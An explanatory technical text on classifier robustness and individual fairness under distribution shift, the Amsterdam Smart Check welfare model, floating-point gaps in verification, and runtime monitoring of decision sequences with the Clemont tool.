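A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs that developers tested and those that arrive later. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of 23 such shifts on 706 image classifiers trained for robustness in *OODRobustBench*. The shifts include 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and noise, as well as other collections of images with the same classes. The researchers attacked the classifiers on the shifted images and counted how many of those images the classifiers still labelled correctly.

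On average, this share fell by 18 percentage points for CIFAR-10 models trained against L∞ attacks, 20 points for CIFAR-10 models trained against L2 attacks, and 27 points for ImageNet models. Fog alone lowered it by 30 points for the first group. When the images stayed the same but the attacks were of kinds or sizes the models had not trained against, the drops were 18, 42 and 22 points, respectively.

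These figures mix two effects. A classifier may label more of the shifted images wrongly to begin with, which is not a violation of the pair condition, or attacks may change more of its correct labels, which is. The results for the CIFAR-10 model that was most robust on ordinary images allow a rough separation:

| Share of images | Ordinary test images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without an attack | 93.2% | 76.0% |
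| Correct under attack | 70.7% | 44.4% |
| Correct, but the attack changes the label | 22.5% | 31.6% |

The last row is the difference between the two above it. About two thirds of the 26-point fall in robustness comes from ordinary mistakes. But the share of images with a known violation nearby also rises, from 22.5% to at least 31.6%.

Robustness on ordinary images predicts robustness on shifted ones well, so a developer who picks the better model in tests usually gets the better model in deployment. One exception ranked 22nd on ordinary images and 57th after the shifts, mainly because its robustness fell sharply on noisy images. Some developers now report both kinds of result. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025), for example, evaluates its training method on OODRobustBench as well as on the usual test images.

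Certificates shrink as well. Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, studied randomized smoothing, a method that adds random noise to an input many times and outputs the label that the classifier gives most often. If the most common label has probability p₁, the runner-up has probability p₂ and the noise has standard deviation σ, nobody can change the answer by moving the input less than

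r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, probabilities of 90% and 10% give a radius of about 0.64. If fog makes the classifier less sure and the probabilities become 70% and 30%, the radius falls to about 0.26.

Sun and colleagues found that the average certified radius on CIFAR-10 fell by up to 56% on images with corruptions such as fog and frost. Certificates for foggy images are still valid, but they cover smaller neighbourhoods. A developer who measured the radii only on clear images would expect far more protection than the classifier provides in bad weather.

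### Fairness on new people

Measured fairness can drop on new data even when they come from the same distribution as the training data. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) compares several methods that impose fairness during training. It tests them on COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants, with gender as the protected attribute, and finds that every method was less fair on unseen people than on the training data, particularly when there was little training data.

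*From Fragile to Certified* (2025) draws 1,000 records from HELOC, a dataset about home equity credit, trains a simple classifier and measures its group fairness. The result varied widely over 10,000 repetitions, each with a new sample. A lender that checks fairness on only one sample of this size may therefore get a good result by chance.

When the population does change, the effect depends on the definition of fairness. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) compares two forms of group fairness. Equalized odds requires the classifier to accept qualified people at the same rate in every group, and likewise for unqualified people. Demographic parity requires the same overall acceptance rate in every group. The paper considers a shift in which the share of qualified people changes in some groups, but within each group, qualified people look the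 same to the classifier as before, as do unqualified people.

If π is the share of a group that is qualified, and the classifier accepts a share t of its qualified members and f of its unqualified members, the group's acceptance rate is πt + (1 − π)f. Suppose half of each of two groups is qualified, and t is 80% and f is 20% in both. Both groups then have an acceptance rate of 50%, so the classifier satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds. If the qualified share of one group rises to 70%, its acceptance rate rises to 62%. Demographic parity now fails by 12 percentage points, but equalized odds still holds because t and f have not changed. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a useful classifier can satisfy demographic parity both before and after such a shift only if the changes in the two groups happen to match in a particular way.

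For individual fairness, if A and B get opposite answers this year, the same classifier will give them opposite answers next year. A shift changes only how often such pairs turn up. For example, if a recession cut C's income from 0.75 to 0.55, C's score would fall to 0.25, and some of C's neighbours would be on the other side of the threshold. C would be newly at risk of a violation even though the lender's rule hadn't changed.

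There is less direct evidence on whether individual fairness carries over to new data. The survey *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) notes that many studies of how fairness carries over use group fairness, which does not capture how individuals are treated.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Between 2019 and 2023, the city of Amsterdam developed and piloted Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) presents a joint investigation of the model by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave the journalists several versions of the model and ran their tests on the city's own data.

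Smart Check computed a risk score from 15 features, none of which was gender or nationality. The city chose to measure group fairness by the share of each group's applicants that the model wrongly flagged. In a test on real applications in 2022, which had no consequences for the applicants, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

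The developers then reweighted the training data, for example by giving less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications contained real errors. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. The city's entry on Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's website, listed its bias analysis among the advantages of the new approach.

In the live pilot, from June to August 2023, the model was again biased, but in the opposite direction. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch nationals. The model also selected more people for investigation than the city had intended. The city stopped the pilot in November 2023, after nearly 1,600 applications.

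The cause is still unclear. The training data came from past investigations, and more than half of those cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the real population. Lighthouse Reports thinks this explains why the model flagged too many people, but not why the bias changed direction. Chance may also have contributed, because there were so few applications.

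The case shows that a fairness result from before deployment may not hold afterwards, but it concerns group fairness. The published figures do not show whether Smart Check treated near-identical applicants differently. A monitor also could not have found this bias by comparing pairs of decisions, because only an investigation can establish that a flag was wrong.

### The network that runs

Even inside a certified neighbourhood, a live input is safe only if the deployed program computes the function that the verifier analysed. Verifiers usually treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round after each operation.

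Rounding can make the result of a floating-point calculation depend on the order of operations. In single precision, a common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. Subtracting before adding 1 gives 1. In double precision, which uses 64 bits, both orders give 1.

The loan classifier has the same problem at its threshold. An applicant with income 0.60 and debt 0.40 has a score of exactly 0.20 and should get the loan. A program that uses double precision computes a score very slightly below its stored value of 0.20 and refuses the loan. In single precision, the program computes a score very slightly above the stored value and approves the loan.

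Szász and colleagues proved that a verifier can be sound for the ideal network without being sound for the deployed one. The deployed network's order of operations depends on hardware and software, and can change from run to run when calculations run in parallel. They tested several well-known verifiers on networks designed to expose this gap, and all of them gave guarantees that the deployed networks did not meet. Running the verifier at higher precision does not help, because the result still describes the ideal network.

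Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* that earlier programs for certifying globally robust networks were unsound in some circumstances, and wrote a replacement with a machine-checked proof of correctness. The proof assumes that the network uses exact arithmetic, but the gap between this assumption and the arithmetic used in deployment seems to matter much less for ordinary networks.

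Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched for certificates from this program that rounding makes false. Such certificates exist, but in three normally trained image classifiers the search found them only for changes of about two millionths or less, at inputs placed next to a class boundary. At the usual values of ε, between 0.141 and 0.3 in L2 distance, the search did not refute any test image's certificate. It could have missed some false certificates, but most images passed with a margin far larger than the rounding errors.

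Murray also built a certifier that accounts for rounding. It calculates how far rounding could move the scores anywhere in the neighbourhood and requires the winning score's lead to be correspondingly larger. It takes milliseconds per input and loses few certificates on most of the networks tested. So far it covers only fully connected networks.

A more direct solution would be to verify the deployed code itself. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code. On average, the verifiers gave the correct verdict on 11% and a wrong one on 3%, and they could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

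Retraining, like rounding, can make the deployed network differ from the one that was verified. Hospitals, for example, may want to retrain a classifier on new data as new patients arrive, but the retrained classifier is a new function and needs new proofs.

### Three replies

Offline verification can be global, covering every input, including those that nobody anticipated. Where global verification succeeds, it fully answers the first three premises, because if no two possible inputs form a violation, no two live inputs can. Some networks in real use are small enough to attempt it. Athavale and colleagues tested their tool on networks that classify particles at CERN and recognise human activity on wearable devices. The methods are also still improving, and *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) applies branch and bound to global robustness. But current tools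 cannot handle large image networks, and any proof for a classifier with a class boundary must leave out cases close to that boundary, such as A and B. A global proof about the ideal network also does not show that the deployed program behaves the same way.

Tests can also support a probabilistic guarantee. Suppose a lender draws 1,000 applicants at random and a verifier proves the classifier locally robust at all of them. Then, with 95% confidence, the classifier is robust at all but at most 0.3% of applicants from the same population. This guarantee covers untested applicants as long as the population stays the same.

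Testing random pairs of people before deployment can miss individual fairness violations that appear later, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of people. If a classifier violates individual fairness on one in a million random pairs of applicants, a developer who tests a few thousand pairs will almost certainly find no violations. But 10,000 applicants form about 50 million pairs, which would contain about 50 violations on average.

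Some guarantees allow for a limited shift. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) measures shift by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the data must move to turn one distribution into another. It guarantees a minimum accuracy for every distribution within a stated distance of the original, for instance after changes in colour or brightness. *From Fragile to Certified* does the same for group fairness by calculating the worst value within such a distance. In its credit experiment, the true value was usually better than this worst case, so the bound usually held. The developer still has to decide in advance how large a shift to allow for, and next year's applicants may differ by more.

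Developers can refresh their test sets and simulate some changes before deployment. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) simulates a change in the sizes of demographic groups by giving more weight to some people in the data, but this cannot add kinds of people who are missing from the data. The method in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* verifies similar inputs together, which reduces the computation needed to repeat local checks.

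New test cases for failures that nobody anticipated have to come from deployment. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) proposes logging every failure that a runtime monitor detects and using the logs to retrain the model and improve the rules it must satisfy. In a driving simulator, the paper's pedestrian detector met its safety requirement in 99% of normal scenarios but failed without warning in 31 of 100 scenarios with heavy rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. A monitor that checked whether the detector kept detecting nearby pedestrians with high confidence caught 29 of these failures. In the other two, the detector had confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, which no rule covered.

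The lender, too, can add A and B to its tests only after it learns that they got opposite decisions. Neither applicant can see the other's file, so the lender may never find out unless someone compares the decisions.

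## Robustness as a property of the decisions actually made

Someone who compares the lender's decisions works with a list of inputs and outputs, not with the classifier itself. Gupta and colleagues define robustness for such a list. In a decision sequence (x₁, z₁), …, (xₙ, zₙ), each output zᵢ is the classifier's answer D(xᵢ). The sequence is runtime robust if

for every i and j from 1 to n, d_X(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ ε implies d_Z(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≤ δ.

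Runtime robustness applies the pair condition only to pairs of inputs that have both arrived. With ε = 0.05, the lender's sequence is runtime robust after C and A arrive, but not after B does. The three applicants would have produced the same violation in any order.

Gupta and colleagues define runtime robustness this way because a classifier with violations may still be acceptable if the inputs that expose them never occur. The loan classifier has violations all along its threshold. Suppose everyone who applies this year scores above 0.40 or below 0. Any two applicants who get different answers then have scores more than 0.40 apart, so they are never similar, and this year's decisions are runtime robust. If A and B apply next year, that year's decisions won't be runtime robust, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

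### What a proof about the classifier implies for a run

Gupta and colleagues prove that runtime robustness is weaker than global robustness. Their theorem has two halves:

1. Every decision sequence of a globally robust classifier is runtime robust.
2. A classifier that has produced a runtime robust sequence need not be globally robust.

The first half holds because any two inputs in a sequence are also possible inputs, so global robustness covers every pair. The argument doesn't depend on where the inputs came from, so it holds under any distribution shift, even if an attacker picks every input.

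A single violation therefore proves that the classifier is not globally robust. This is already known for the loan classifier, because no classifier with a class boundary can be globally robust. But if a developer has a proof of global robustness for a classifier that outputs probabilities, a violation means that the proof is wrong or that the deployed program differs from the function the verifier analysed.

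The loan classifier proves the second half, because its decisions on C and A are runtime robust but it is not globally robust. More generally, any runtime robust sequence produced by a classifier D with at least two labels could also have come from a classifier that is not globally robust. Suppose an input x′ is not in the sequence but is within ε of some other input x, and let D′ agree with D everywhere except at x′, where it gives a label different from D(x). D′ would have produced the same sequence, but it gives x and x′ different labels, so it is not globally robust.

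This construction needs an unseen input with a neighbour. Gupta and colleagues assume only that there are infinitely many possible inputs, which doesn't guarantee one. If the inputs are the whole numbers and ε is 0.5, no two different inputs are similar, so every classifier is globally robust. In the lender's case, a suitable x′ always exists because every applicant has infinitely many possible neighbours and a sequence contains finitely many people. Someone who sees only the decisions can't tell D from D′, so a robust run of any length cannot prove that a black-box classifier like the lender's is globally robust.

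Local certificates can guarantee that a run is robust. If a verifier has proved the classifier locally robust at a live input, the output there agrees to within δ with the output at every similar input in the sequence. Each pair of similar inputs therefore needs only one certificate, so the run is guaranteed to be robust if at most one live input lacks a certificate. If several lack certificates, a monitor has to compare only those inputs with each other. Among the lender's applicants, C is locally robust and A and B are not, so the only pair that could be a violation is A and B.

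Certificates at test inputs help only with live inputs well inside a certified neighbourhood, so they are not enough, as the lender's two invented applicants showed. If the distance obeys the triangle inequality, as L∞ and L2 do, a proof that every input within r of a test input gets the same label also shows that the classifier is locally robust at every live input within r − ε of that test input. With ε = 0.05, a proof out to 0.25 around the lender's first test applicant would cover live applicants up to 0.20 away, including C but not A or B.

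A robust run does not imply local robustness at the inputs it contains. For example, the sequence C, A is runtime robust although the classifier is not locally robust at A. A violation, however, shows that the classifier is not locally robust at either of the two inputs involved.

### Why later decisions cannot repair a violation

Each new decision adds pairs to the sequence and removes none, so once A and B have received different answers, the violation remains no matter which decisions follow. Even if a loan officer overrules the classifier and approves B, the classifier's two outputs stay in the record.

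Computer scientists call a requirement of this kind a safety property. Such a property forbids a "bad thing", in this case a violation of robustness. *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) describes the bad thing as something that an observer can detect in finite time and that no later event can remedy.

This limits the verdicts a monitor can give. In the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a monitor outputs "true", "false" or "inconclusive", depending on what can be inferred from the events so far. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021) points out that a monitor for a safety property can report only "false" or "inconclusive", because the next event could always violate the property. If the lender's 1,000 decisions contain no violation, the run is robust so far, but it may not be after the next applicant.

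For some requirements that relate several decisions, a monitor cannot even reach the verdict "false". For example, a rule might require that for every applicant a lender refuses, it also refuses a similar applicant from the other ethnic group. No finite list of decisions can break this rule, because such an applicant may still apply and be refused later. Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025) explain in *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* that requirements that mix "for every" with "there exists" over observed executions generally cannot be monitored without further knowledge of the system. Runtime robustness avoids this problem because it uses only "for every".

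*Algorithmic Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2025) studies fairness as a running average over a sequence of coin tosses and shows that the t-th toss can move the average by at most 1/t. Such an average changes slowly, but it can recover. If 2 of a lender's first 10 loans go to women and 8 of the next 10 do, the share rises from 20% to 50%. A monitor can update this share from the previous share, the number of loans and the newest loan, without storing earlier decisions. A monitor of runtime robustness, by contrast, has to store every past decision, because any past input might be similar to one that arrives years later, and it has to search this growing store for each new input.

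For each new decision, Gupta and colleagues' monitor outputs a witness set, which contains every past decision that forms a violation with the new one. B's witness set contains A. If the next applicant resembles no earlier applicant, that applicant's witness set is empty, although the sequence as a whole is still not robust. The sequence is runtime robust only if every witness set so far has been empty. A monitor that output only "robust" or "not robust" would provide no new information after the first violation, because one violation makes the whole sequence not robust.

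A single decision cannot be a violation, because an input is at distance zero from itself and so is its output. If the lender approves A and then refuses B, the monitor can therefore raise an alarm only at the second decision. The alarm is immediate if refusing B was the mistake, but if approving A was the mistake, it comes late, and the lender may already have paid out the money.

### Local, global and runtime robustness compared

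The table assumes a classifier that stays the same throughout.

| | Local robustness | Global robustness | Runtime robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs it covers | One fixed input and every possible input within ε of it | Every pair of possible inputs at most ε apart | Every pair of inputs in one decision sequence at most ε apart |
| Access needed | Usually the classifier's internals for a proof; queries are enough for a counterexample | The same | Only the inputs and outputs in the sequence |
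| When the verdict comes | Usually before deployment, once someone has chosen the input | Before deployment | During deployment, after each decision |
| What "yes" proves | No possible input near the fixed one gets a dissimilar output | No two similar inputs will ever get dissimilar outputs | The decisions made so far contain no violation |
| What "no" proves | A possible input near the fixed one gets a dissimilar output, so global robustness fails too | Some pair of possible inputs is a violation, though it may never arrive | Two actual inputs are a violation, so global robustness fails, as does local robustness at both inputs |

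A robustness violation found at runtime is more informative than one found before deployment, because it involves inputs that somebody actually submitted. However, a finding of robustness is less informative at runtime, because it doesn't cover inputs that have not yet arrived.

### Classifiers that change or use chance

The definition assumes one fixed function D. Suppose the lender raises its threshold from 0.20 to 0.30 after approving A, and the classifier then refuses a new applicant with the same income and debt as A. The distance between the two inputs is zero but the outputs differ, so a monitor that has access only to inputs and outputs raises an alarm. Under the definition, however, the two decisions don't belong to one decision sequence, because no single function produces both outputs.

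The theorem no longer applies if the classifier is updated during monitoring. A lender that approves everyone in March and refuses everyone in April uses a globally robust classifier in each month, but the combined record contains many violations. An operator who wants to test each version separately can clear the monitor's memory at every update, but the monitor then has no earlier decisions to compare with new ones. If the operator instead keeps the memory and stores the version number with each decision, the old comparisons remain available and the operator can see which alarms involve decisions from different versions.

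An alarm raised by comparing decisions from before and after an update may or may not indicate unfairness. *Individual Fairness in Hindsight* (Gupta and Kamble, 2018) compares two fairness criteria that give different answers. One, fairness-across-time, requires that similar people receive similar treatment regardless of when they apply. In the paper's example, a bank enters a new market and knows only each applicant's age. If it lends a certain amount to its first 18-year-old, it must lend the same amount to every later one, even after it learns that the amount was a mistake. Gupta and Kamble prove that, except in trivial settings, the resulting loss relative to the best individually fair policy grows in proportion to the number of decisions.

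Gupta and Kamble's alternative, fairness-in-hindsight, compares each decision only with earlier ones. A person may be treated better than similar people were before, but worse only to the extent that the differences between them justify. A bank can then begin with small loans to everybody and raise the amounts for some groups once it knows who repays. Gupta and Kamble liken this to legal precedent, which binds later rulings but seldom reopens old ones. *Algorithmic Challenges in Ensuring Fairness at the Time of Decision* (2021) takes a similar position, on the grounds that requiring fairness across all times often rules out any change.

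Fairness-in-hindsight treats approving A and then refusing B as unfair, but allows refusing B and then approving A. Runtime robustness treats both orders as violations, so an operator who thinks decisions should be allowed to improve over time should expect some alarms that need no correction.

Randomised classifiers also fall outside the definition, because the same input can get different outputs. The randomised lending rule that meets Dwork and colleagues' fairness condition gives A a 61% chance of approval and B a 59.5% chance. If the draws are independent, A and B get different answers about 48% of the time (0.61 × 0.405 + 0.39 × 0.595). Two applications from A would get different answers about as often, so alarms about the labels would only show that the lender uses chance.

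If the lender records the probabilities, a monitor can compare those instead and will find no violation between A and B. If it records only the labels, comparing past decisions is not enough. As Albarghouthi and Vinitsky (2019) note in *Fairness-Aware Programming*, a monitor would have to run a randomised classifier repeatedly on each input to estimate its output distribution.

### Consistent mistakes and isolated inputs

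A classifier can be runtime robust and wrong every time. If Yang and Wang's detector labelled a pedestrian as a statue in every similar image, a monitor would find no violation. The monitor would raise an alarm only when the detector got one of these images right, because the correct label would disagree with the earlier ones. Similarly, if a lender has wrongly refused 20 similar people, refusing a 21st causes no alarm, but approving that person puts all 20 earlier decisions into the witness set. The size of a witness set therefore doesn't show whether the new decision or the earlier ones are mistaken.

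An input with no neighbour satisfies the condition automatically. C is more than 0.05 from both A and B, so the classifier could have given C either answer without causing a violation. Gupta and colleagues' monitor outputs an empty witness set in this case, and also for an applicant who got the same answer as all 50 similar predecessors. An operator who wants to distinguish these cases needs another number, such as how many past inputs were within ε.

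This matters most for images, because separately taken photographs are practically never within 8/255 of each other. An ordinary stream of photographs is therefore almost always runtime robust, whatever labels the classifier gives. Gupta and colleagues included deliberately altered images in the sequences they monitored. A larger ε or a semantic distance gives live inputs more neighbours, but may also count inputs as similar when their correct labels differ. Querying the classifier on invented neighbours would also help, but the monitor would no longer check only decisions actually made.

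### Checks that look similar

Albarghouthi and Vinitsky's system comes closest to runtime robustness. A programmer attaches a fairness rule to a Python function, and the system checks the rule each time the function makes a decision. One rule requires the probability that two similar people get different outcomes to be less than 5%. To check it, the system stores all past decisions and compares each new one with them, as Gupta and colleagues' monitors do.

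The rule concerns a probability in the whole population, however, so one pair like A and B does not break it. The system has to estimate the probability and work out how far off the estimate might be. Albarghouthi and Vinitsky show that when the share of pairs with some feature is estimated from all pairs among n decisions, the chance of an error of t or more is at most 2·exp(−nt²/2). With 1,000 decisions and t = 0.1, this bound is about 1.3%. The fairness rule needs more data, because it divides one such share (similar pairs with different outcomes) by another (similar pairs), and the errors compound. The system also has to allow for repeating the test after every decision.

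In one simulation, a classifier predicted whether people had a high income, and two people counted as similar if their education levels differed by at most 2. The system needed about 5,000 decisions to conclude that the classifier broke the 5% rule, although the estimated probability was about 45%. A monitor of runtime robustness would have raised an alarm at the first pair of similar people with different predictions. But a rule about probabilities can allow a few unavoidable cases near a class boundary that would violate runtime robustness. However, the system's conclusions depend on the assumption that people arrive independently from a fixed population, which isn't needed to detect a violation of runtime robustness.

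Situation testing comes from discrimination law and looks for differences between groups. *k-NN as an implementation of situation testing for discrimination discovery and prevention* (Luong, Ruggieri and Turini, 2011) applies it to a table of past decisions. For each person, the method finds the most similar people in a legally protected group and the most similar people outside it, and compares the decisions the two sets received. If a woman was refused a loan, and so were 7 of the 10 women most similar to her but only 2 of the 10 most similar men, her refusal would look like discrimination. The method then trains a model on the flagged cases to describe where discrimination occurs. It can also change the flagged decisions before someone trains a new classifier on the table.

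The lender's refusal of B after approving A would have little effect on the result of such a test, because one odd pair does not create a significant difference between groups. Runtime robustness also does not require A and B to belong to different groups. The two approaches also treat isolated people differently. A search for the 10 nearest neighbours returns 10 people even if they are far away, while a search within a fixed radius may return nobody.

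Some security tools also store queries, but they do so to detect attacks. An attacker who can't see a classifier's internals typically searches for an adversarial example by submitting many slightly different versions of one image. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a detector that stores each user's recent queries. It computes the average distance from a new query to the nearest stored ones and flags the user if that average is too small. It doesn't compare the classifier's outputs, so it can flag 1,000 near-copies that all received the same label, even though that sequence is runtime robust. It would never compare A with B, because they are different users.

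Judging inputs by closeness alone also produces false alarms. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) gives the example of a surveillance camera, whose successive frames look alike even when there is no attack. The paper's detector adds a second stage that examines the classifier's output scores. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, which leaves a pattern over time that ordinary frames should lack. The detector uses the outputs as evidence of an attack and does not check whether similar inputs were treated alike.

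An attacker can also build an adversarial example on a different model and submit it only once. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their detector cannot catch this. A runtime robustness monitor can, provided that the classifier has also processed the original image, or another close neighbour with a different label.

Out-of-distribution detectors and drift monitors are designed to detect unfamiliar data. An out-of-distribution detector estimates whether a single input is unlike the classifier's training data. It should not flag A or B if their incomes and debts are typical. It might flag an applicant with an unprecedented combination of income and debt. A runtime robustness monitor cannot be used to assess the decision about that applicant until someone similar applies.

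A drift monitor compares recent inputs or outputs as a whole with those from an earlier period. If a recession lowered most applicants' incomes, the monitor could raise an alarm even if every pair of similar applicants had received the same decision. If the applicants stayed much the same, the monitor would probably miss A and B, since two decisions barely change statistics computed over thousands.

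## How a monitor searches past decisions for violations

The 1,001st decision in a sequence forms 1,000 new pairs with the decisions before it, and any of these pairs could be a violation. Gupta and colleagues wrote a tool called Clemont that checks them as soon as the decision arrives. It uses only inputs and outputs, so its speed does not depend on the size of the classifier. For each new decision (x, z), Clemont does the following:

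1. It searches its memory for every past input within ε of x.
2. Among these, it keeps the decisions whose output is more than δ away from z.
3. It reports the decisions it kept as the witness set. If there are any, this is an alarm.
4. It adds (x, z) to its memory.

The witness set is therefore

{(xᵢ, zᵢ) : d_X(x, xᵢ) ≤ ε and d_Z(z, zᵢ) > δ}.

With the L∞ distance and ε = 0.05, Clemont raises no alarm when the lender's applicants C and A arrive, but raises one when B arrives, with A as the only witness.

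The first step, the search, takes nearly all of the computation. The monitor has to finish searching before the next decision arrives, or it will fall behind.

### Turning violations into neighbours

Finding all stored points within a given distance of a new point is a well-studied problem called fixed-radius nearest-neighbour search. Gupta and colleagues reduce monitoring to this problem by treating each decision, input and output together, as one point. They define the distance between two decisions (x, z) and (x′, z′) as

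d_X(x, x′) if d_Z(z, z′) ≥ δ, and ∞ otherwise.

Two decisions with similar outputs are then infinitely far apart, so a pair counts as neighbours only if it is a violation. A and B are 0.02 apart, while A and C are infinitely far apart because both got loans.

The formula uses "≥ δ" where the definition of the witness set uses "> δ", so they differ only when two outputs are exactly δ apart. For example, if δ is 0.25 and two similar applicants have approval probabilities of 0.50 and 0.75, the pair is a violation under the formula but not under the definition. The difference has no effect when outputs are labels at distance 0 or 1 and δ is between 0 and 1. Replacing "≥" with ">" in the formula removes the mismatch.

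This distance also breaks the triangle inequality. If a second applicant with A's income and debt also gets a loan, that applicant and A are each 0.02 from B but infinitely far from each other. Many fast search methods use the triangle inequality to rule out points without checking them, so they cannot use this distance directly. A program can instead search by the distance between inputs and then discard neighbours that got a similar output. If the outputs are labels, it can also keep a separate memory for each label and search only the memories of the other labels.

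### Brute force

The simplest search compares the new input with every stored one, which takes O(dn) time for n stored decisions with d features each. Because the monitor repeats this search for every new decision, the total time grows with the square of the number of decisions. Checking 1,000 decisions takes about 500,000 comparisons, and checking a million takes about 500 billion.

Brute-force search is still hard to outperform on short histories, because computers can scan a long list of numbers in order very quickly. Clemont uses Faiss, a highly optimised library from Meta, for this search.

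### Trees and sorted lists

Other methods first build an index, a data structure that lets the search skip most of the stored points. Gupta and colleagues chose two such methods as examples.

A k-d tree splits the points into two groups at some value of one feature, then keeps splitting each group until every group is small. Suppose the tree for C and A splits at an income of 0.70. B's neighbours must have incomes between 0.55 and 0.65, so the search can ignore C's side of the tree. For an applicant with an income of 0.68, the search would have to cover both sides.

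Building the tree takes O(dn log n) time, and finding all m neighbours of a new point takes O(d·n^(1−1/d) + d·m). With a million decisions in memory, n^(1−1/d) is 1,000 for two features, about 400,000 for 15 features and over 995,000 for the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image. For images, this bound is therefore hardly better than the bound for brute force.

Sorting-based search gives each point a single number, called a key, and sorts the points by it. The keys of two points must never differ by more than the L2 distance between the points. For the lender, one suitable key is the score (income minus debt) divided by √2, which is 0.318 for C, 0.156 for A and 0.134 for B. When B arrives, the search only has to consider stored points with keys between 0.084 and 0.184. It finds these points quickly because the keys are sorted, and it computes the actual distance only to A.

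This index is faster to build than a k-d tree but does not support L∞ distance. For example, if one applicant has 0.05 more income and 0.05 less debt than another, they are 0.05 apart in L∞, but their keys differ by 0.07, so the search would wrongly skip a neighbour.

### Rebuilding the index from time to time

Both indexes are meant for a fixed set of points, but a monitor's memory grows with every decision. Rebuilding the index each time would be too slow, so Clemont keeps two memories. It searches the long-term memory with an index and the short-term memory by brute force. The short-term memory holds the decisions received since the last rebuild. Once it reaches τ decisions, Clemont moves them to the long-term memory and rebuilds the index.

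Let f(n) be the time to build an index of n points, g(n) the time to search it, and h(i) the time to search i points by brute force. The average time per decision is then

T(τ) = (f(n + τ) + τ·g(n) + h(1) + … + h(τ)) / τ.

Raising τ makes rebuilds less frequent but brute-force searches longer. Suppose a rebuild takes 2 seconds, an indexed search 1 millisecond, and brute force 1 microsecond per stored decision. Then T(τ) is about 2,000,000/τ + 1,000 + τ/2 microseconds. This is smallest at τ = 2,000, where the average is 3 milliseconds. With a million stored decisions, using only brute force would take one second for each new decision.

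Every rebuild causes a two-second pause, which the average doesn't show, and new decisions have to wait until it ends. Gupta and colleagues leave buffering these decisions to future work. They also plan to add newer kinds of k-d tree that can take in new points without a complete rebuild.

### A two-level search with decision diagrams

Gupta and colleagues also designed their own search, which indexes each decision immediately but works only for L∞. It divides the input space into cells by splitting the range of each numerical feature into intervals of width ε and leaving categorical features as they are. All inputs in the same cell as a given input are within ε of it, and any others within ε are in adjacent cells.

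With ε = 0.05, the lender's square of incomes and debts has 400 cells, each with at most eight neighbours. With 15 numerical features, a cell can have more than 14 million neighbours, far too many to look up one by one. Clemont therefore records the occupied cells in a binary decision diagram, a compact graph of yes-or-no tests on bits that engineers use to verify hardware and software. A second diagram records which cells are adjacent. By combining the two, Clemont finds all the occupied cells in and around the new input's cell. There are three possible results:

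1. The new input's cell and all its neighbours are empty. No past input is within ε, so the search is over. Gupta and colleagues expect this result most of the time.
2. The new input's own cell is occupied, but its neighbours are empty. Every past input in the cell is within ε, so the search returns them all without computing a distance.
3. At least one neighbouring cell is occupied. The inputs there may or may not be within ε, so Clemont checks the inputs in all these occupied cells by brute force.

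A's cell covers incomes from 0.60 to 0.65 and debts from 0.40 to 0.45. C is not in this cell or next to it, so the search finds nothing when A arrives. B falls into A's cell, so the search returns A, and because A and B have opposite outputs, A is a witness. If someone with an income of 0.68 and a debt of 0.42 applied next, they would fall into the neighbouring cell. Brute force would find that A is 0.06 away and B 0.08, both too far.

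In the worst case, an operation on a diagram takes time proportional to the number of possible cells, which grows exponentially with the number of features. Software libraries for these diagrams are usually much faster.

### Splitting the features among processors

Under L∞, two inputs are within ε of each other exactly when they are within ε on every feature. A monitor can therefore split the features among processors that search past decisions in parallel, and keep only the decisions that every processor returns.

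Suppose the lender's memory also contains someone with an income of 0.61 and a debt of 0.10. When B arrives, the processor that compares incomes returns this person and A. The processor that compares debts returns only A, so A is the only neighbour.

The same shortcut is not exact for L2. If two applicants differ by 0.04 in both income and debt, each processor accepts the pair, but their L2 distance is 0.057, which is over the limit. A monitor could still split the search this way if it then checked the full L2 distance for each remaining pair.

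Adding processors speeds up the search only up to a point. When each processor has fewer features to compare, more stored inputs look similar to the new one, and the monitor spends longer combining the results. Gupta and colleagues found that the best number of processor threads depends on the number of features.

### Time and memory in tests

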